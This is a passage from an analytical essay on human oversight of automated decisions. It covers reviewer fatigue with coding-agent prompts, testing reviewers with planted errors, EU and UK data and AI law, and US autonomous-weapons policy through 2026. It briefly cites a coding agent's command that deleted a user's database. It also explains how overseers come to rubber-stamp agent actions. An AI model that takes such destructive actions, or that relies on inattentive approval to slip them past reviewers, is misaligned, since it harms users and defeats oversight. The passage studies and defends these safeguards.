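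People pay less attention to each prompt when there are more of them. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in a session, and the user catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's test. If the dangerous commands are spread evenly, a user who sees all 200 commands will catch 8% of the dangerous ones. If the software shows only the 50 riskiest commands, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, the user will catch about 15%.

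On these numbers, showing only 50 prompts catches more dangerous commands than asking about everything, as long as the software includes at least 47% of the dangerous commands in those 50. The calculation assumes that the extra prompts caused the testers' decline. Even the better result misses 85% of the dangerous commands, so changing the number of prompts is no substitute for limiting what the agent can reach.

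Users can regain some of the lost chances by reviewing work in batches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a sensible unit of work and then show all the changes together. The user can then see how the changes fit together, which is difficult when they arrive one at a time. Batch review suits file edits, because the user can restore the old version, but it would come too late to save a deleted database.

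### Testing whether approval is real

In a working draft from September 2026, Hsu and colleagues propose that a financial firm should claim human approval only if its records show that reviewers take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If the records show automatic acceptance, they suggest the firm should classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate.

Approval times and rejection rates are easy to collect but can mislead. A long approval time may mean only that the reviewer left the prompt open while making coffee. Someone who rejects 5% of proposals at random to look diligent will catch only about 5% of the wrong ones. A careful reviewer of a very accurate agent, meanwhile, should reject almost nothing.

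A more direct test is for the firm to plant errors, much as airports show their screeners fake weapons. The firm blocks each planted error from taking effect and estimates the catch rate *h* from the share that reviewers reject. It would also need to check how often reviewers reject good proposals, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

A few planted errors can't measure one reviewer's catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 may have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so the results are more useful for a whole team. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Anthropic's were clearly dangerous, whereas the command that deleted Grigorev's database looked like sensible tidying. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers may also be more alert during the test than in ordinary work.

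Recording how long reviewers take and which errors they miss is also workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may use the data to judge employees' performance, and that a measure loses its value once people work to improve their score. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. Hsu and colleagues also want workers protected, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows which approval times or rejection rates indicate careful review. But if a rested and trained team still misses most planted errors, the firm should restrict what the agent can do rather than rely on that team's approval.

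## What do laws and military rules require?

A company can mostly decide for itself how closely people check its coding agents. It has less freedom when software decides who gets a loan, and so does an army when software decides what a missile hits. Few of the rules for such systems follow the popular view that a person should approve the gravest decisions and be able to veto the rest. Under European Union law, the severity of the possible harm determines which systems need oversight, but the law seldom requires a person's approval. US military policy doesn't require a person to approve each use of force.

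### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act (2024) sets out how people must be able to oversee "high-risk" systems. Uses listed as high-risk include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and border control. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

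A company that makes a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

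A veto is enough to meet most of the human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, so it can allow for urgency. Software that ranks emergency calls, for example, is on the high-risk list, but requiring a dispatcher to approve every ranking would delay ambulances for every patient. Article 14 allows the software to rank calls immediately, as long as a dispatcher can move a call up the queue.

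The article also names automation bias and requires makers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. Skitka found in the second experiment that awareness helps only partly. This part of Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, not how many errors they catch, so a system could comply while its overseers miss many of its errors.

The Act comes closest to the popular rule in its treatment of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The separation matters because, as with the two launch officers, a second approval adds little if both people make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are likely here because a search through a million faces picks out the closest lookalikes, and a face that fools the software may well fool both people.

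The two-person check also has a large exception. EU or national law can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these authorities are likely to be among the main users.

The Act deals with urgency most directly in its rules on live facial recognition by police in public places. It bans this use except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority beforehand. In an urgent case they can start and then apply within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. This replaces prior approval with something closer to a veto when time is short. Deleting the results undoes only part of the harm of a mistaken start, because it doesn't undo an arrest.

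Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There is therefore no record yet of how well it works.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts fully automated decisions. Article 22, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A standard example is automatically refusing an online loan application.

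Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate such a decision: a contract with the person makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank can therefore refuse a loan automatically under one of these exceptions and have an employee reconsider it only if the applicant objects. The employee reviews the refusal afterwards rather than approving it in advance, which suits a decision that the bank can still reverse a week later.

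The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and say that a person had decided. European data-protection authorities tried to close it in 2018 with guidelines under which the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed more of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score. The company explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but said the weights it gave to different facts were a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

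The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The EU judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a bank that didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

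Under the ruling, the reviewer's influence on the decision matters more than the reviewer's presence. If a clerk follows the score almost every time, the decision may still fall under Article 22, even if the bank calls it a human decision. Like Hsu and colleagues' test for real approval, this standard could misjudge a careful clerk who follows a very accurate score. That matters less here because applying Article 22 gives applicants rights without implying that the clerk was careless.

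Britain has since moved further towards having humans review automated decisions after they are made. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

### Do oversight duties excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials could overrule it, and some required their involvement to be "meaningful". Green first objects that all three approaches depend on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they do badly.

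His second objection is that the duty makes a flawed system easier to adopt. An agency criticized for using an unreliable risk score can reply that an official makes the final decision. The seller can then blame the official for mistakes, and nobody has to show that the score is good enough to use. Under Green's alternative, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only if a democratically accountable body approved.

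Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are often unreliable but concludes that institutions should be designed to allow for this. His suggestions include making overseers justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve and having groups decide together. Sterz, Baum and colleagues similarly argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the outcome, enough information, enough self-control and the right intentions.

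Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions, but the child-welfare screeners caught many scores that were too low. This evidence doesn't justify a blanket claim that people can't oversee algorithms or a legal presumption that they can.

These replies don't undermine Green's demand for evidence beforehand, which agencies could often meet with little effort. If an agency planted 100 wrong claims and its staff caught 60, it could be fairly confident that their true detection rate was above 50%, which would be more than enough to justify approval in the refund example. A test like this is harder for a system that acts rarely or in an emergency. Green may also underrate a drawback of his proposal, which is that an agency waiting for public approval keeps using its existing process, and that process may be worse than the algorithm.

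### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012. The version that took effect in January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and a commander could exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on.

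The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. If an operator can step in and stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the operator is on the loop. The directive permits all three types.

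Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had noted that people keep citing a requirement for a human in the loop that doesn't exist. Michael Horowitz, who led the policy's 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

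The main safeguard is a review before the weapon is used. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Among other things, they check that testing has been realistic and that operators can understand the controls. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the place of use requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

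The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator before continuing, even if it needs no approval to attack within those limits.

The directive is also unusual in addressing missed actions. It requires designers to minimise failures, but adds that this doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". In the simple model's terms, the Pentagon counts *M* as well as *C*. Article 14 of the AI Act has no comparable warning about the harm a cautious overseer can do.

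#### The exemption for fast attacks

Some autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. The most important exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too great a number. Similar weapons that protect deployed drones are also exempt. In both cases, the weapons may target only equipment, not people.

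This loosens control where time is shortest, although the popular rule would tighten it for a weapon that can kill. In the missile-defence example, waiting for the officer's approval did far more harm than the officer's checks prevented, which shows why the Pentagon would not want to require approval for each shot.

But this argument supports skipping approval during an attack, not skipping the senior review, which takes place months or years earlier. If operators have almost no time to correct a weapon, its design matters more, so Santoro's reasoning would favour a stricter review for these weapons.

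A better defence of the exemption is that such weapons have a narrow task, the military has used them for decades, and they still need testing, legal review and trained operators. But Patriot was also a familiar system when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Restricting the targets to equipment also doesn't fully protect people, since equipment such as an aircraft can have people inside.

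Another gap concerns software that proposes targets. If an AI system draws up a list and an officer accepts each entry, the officer has selected the targets, so a missile fired at them can count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. But an officer who accepts entries without checking them adds little judgment. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran, which their reportedly outdated data had labelled a military facility. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software-run chain from detection to attack as a weapon system.

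### The rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers". The memorandum emphasises the chain of command and holds commanders accountable, but does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It also rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, which had prohibited removing the human from nuclear launch decisions.

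Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. After an accident abroad, a host country could also deny the United States access to its bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing an accident. Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough to analyse such risks, and asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory.

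Horowitz was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, and commanders do have a strong interest in not killing their own troops. But a weapon can seem reliable because its users haven't yet met the conditions in which it fails. The US Army also trusted Patriot's automatic mode before the deaths in 2003.

A yearly review could be an improvement. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. But the review will help only if the Pentagon uses it to learn from errors, not just to remove obstacles.

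The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and it has long said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

In a memo of 28 September, Hegseth told officials who review counter-drone requests to treat any delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). In a corrected version dated 5 November, he told officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

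These orders cover permission to buy and use equipment, not individual shots, but they put the harm of waiting on the record, which few oversight rules do. The risk is that officials will count only mistaken refusals as errors. If reviewers must report every refusal as a risk but get no credit for stopping a jammer that would have disrupted a nearby airport, approval is the safest choice for their careers. A fairer record would also include the accidents that refusals prevented and approvals caused.

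The Pentagon has also clashed with a supplier, Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its AI models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

### What Congress may require

Some members of Congress want to write the directive's main rules into law, which is harder to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI to its version of the annual defence bill. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its aim was to regulate these weapons rather than stop them.

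According to Liang, the draft would require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Weapons would also have to give operators adequate data and keep records of how they selected targets. Like the directive, the draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a review before use. The listed requirements make that phrase more concrete, but they all describe a veto. A weapon that gives its operator half a second to press a stop key might satisfy the requirement to allow intervention, unless the Pentagon also tests whether people can press it in time.

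The draft's most useful innovation may be a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If it also covered the false targets that operators reject, which accident reports leave out, it would help the Pentagon estimate *h*. However, the office that would have to judge whether the weapons work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds, which could leave too few people to analyse the records.

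The House Armed Services Committee took up the gap in the rules on target lists. Its version would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. People usually have longer to make planning decisions, so a check could do more good there than in the last second before a missile fires.

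The later compromise between the two chambers may have changed these provisions. They bind the Pentagon only if Congress passes the bill and the president signs it.

### A treaty without a mandate

Human Rights Watch wants international law to go further than any of these US rules. It has long called for a treaty banning weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. When the 2023 directive came out, the group called it "an inadequate response" to the risks (Human Rights Watch, 2023). After the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, the group urged governments to act quickly (Human Rights Watch, *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, 2026).

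The International Committee of the Red Cross made a more detailed proposal in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict and those designed or used to attack people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, and within limits on the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use. People would have to be able to supervise these weapons and intervene in time.

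This proposal relies more on control at the design stage than on approval. A ship could still fire automatically at incoming missiles on the open sea, but a system could not hunt for soldiers in a city. The ban on attacking people fits the dignity argument, while the limits on place and duration would reduce *e* by keeping a weapon away from situations its designers never tested. The hardest cases would be objects such as the white van, a vehicle that an army would attack because of who or what is inside.

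Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. Its conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028.

Stanciuc blames Russia for the obstruction, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a watered-down agreement that leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

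Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty without the main military powers might still influence them by making some weapons harder to sell or justify in public. It would have less effect on a weapon that an army considers essential, especially if outsiders cannot tell whether a person approved a shot.

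### Severity, time and reversibility

The table shows what each rule makes depend on the three conditions.

| Rule | Severity | Time to act | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | decides which systems it covers and how much oversight they need | matters only as part of the context of use | overseers must be able to reverse an output |
| GDPR, Article 22 | covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | plays no part | people can often contest a decision afterwards |
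| Directive 3000.09 | some non-lethal weapons skip senior review | supervised defences against fast or massed attacks skip senior review | operators must be able to stop a supervised weapon |
| Senate committee's draft | bans AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | keeps the directive's review process | operators must be able to end an attack |
| Red Cross proposal | bans autonomous attacks on people | people must be able to intervene in time | relies on limits set beforehand |

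Severity matters in every row, but it mostly determines whether a system needs oversight at all, not whether a person must approve each action. The bans on AI launch decisions and on autonomous attacks on people most clearly match the popular rule that higher stakes require tighter human control, but neither is yet binding law.

In laws and military rules, reversibility usually means the power to stop or change a decision or action, which is different from being able to undo the harm. An official who reverses a benefit decision can return the money, but an operator who ends an attack can't bring back anyone it has already killed.

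The rules in the table address time the least. Unlike Britain's half-hour rule for nuclear plants, none of them requires a calculation of whether an overseer could notice an error, understand it and act before it was too late. The directive's exemption treats fast attacks differently, but doesn't require the Pentagon to show that the supervising operator has enough time to intervene effectively.

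As a result, a European bank that wants to refuse a loan faces a stricter legal requirement for human involvement than an American crew firing at an incoming missile. This difference makes more sense when judged by both severity and available time than when judged by severity alone, because a loan applicant can wait a few days for someone to read the file, while the crew must act before the missile hits.
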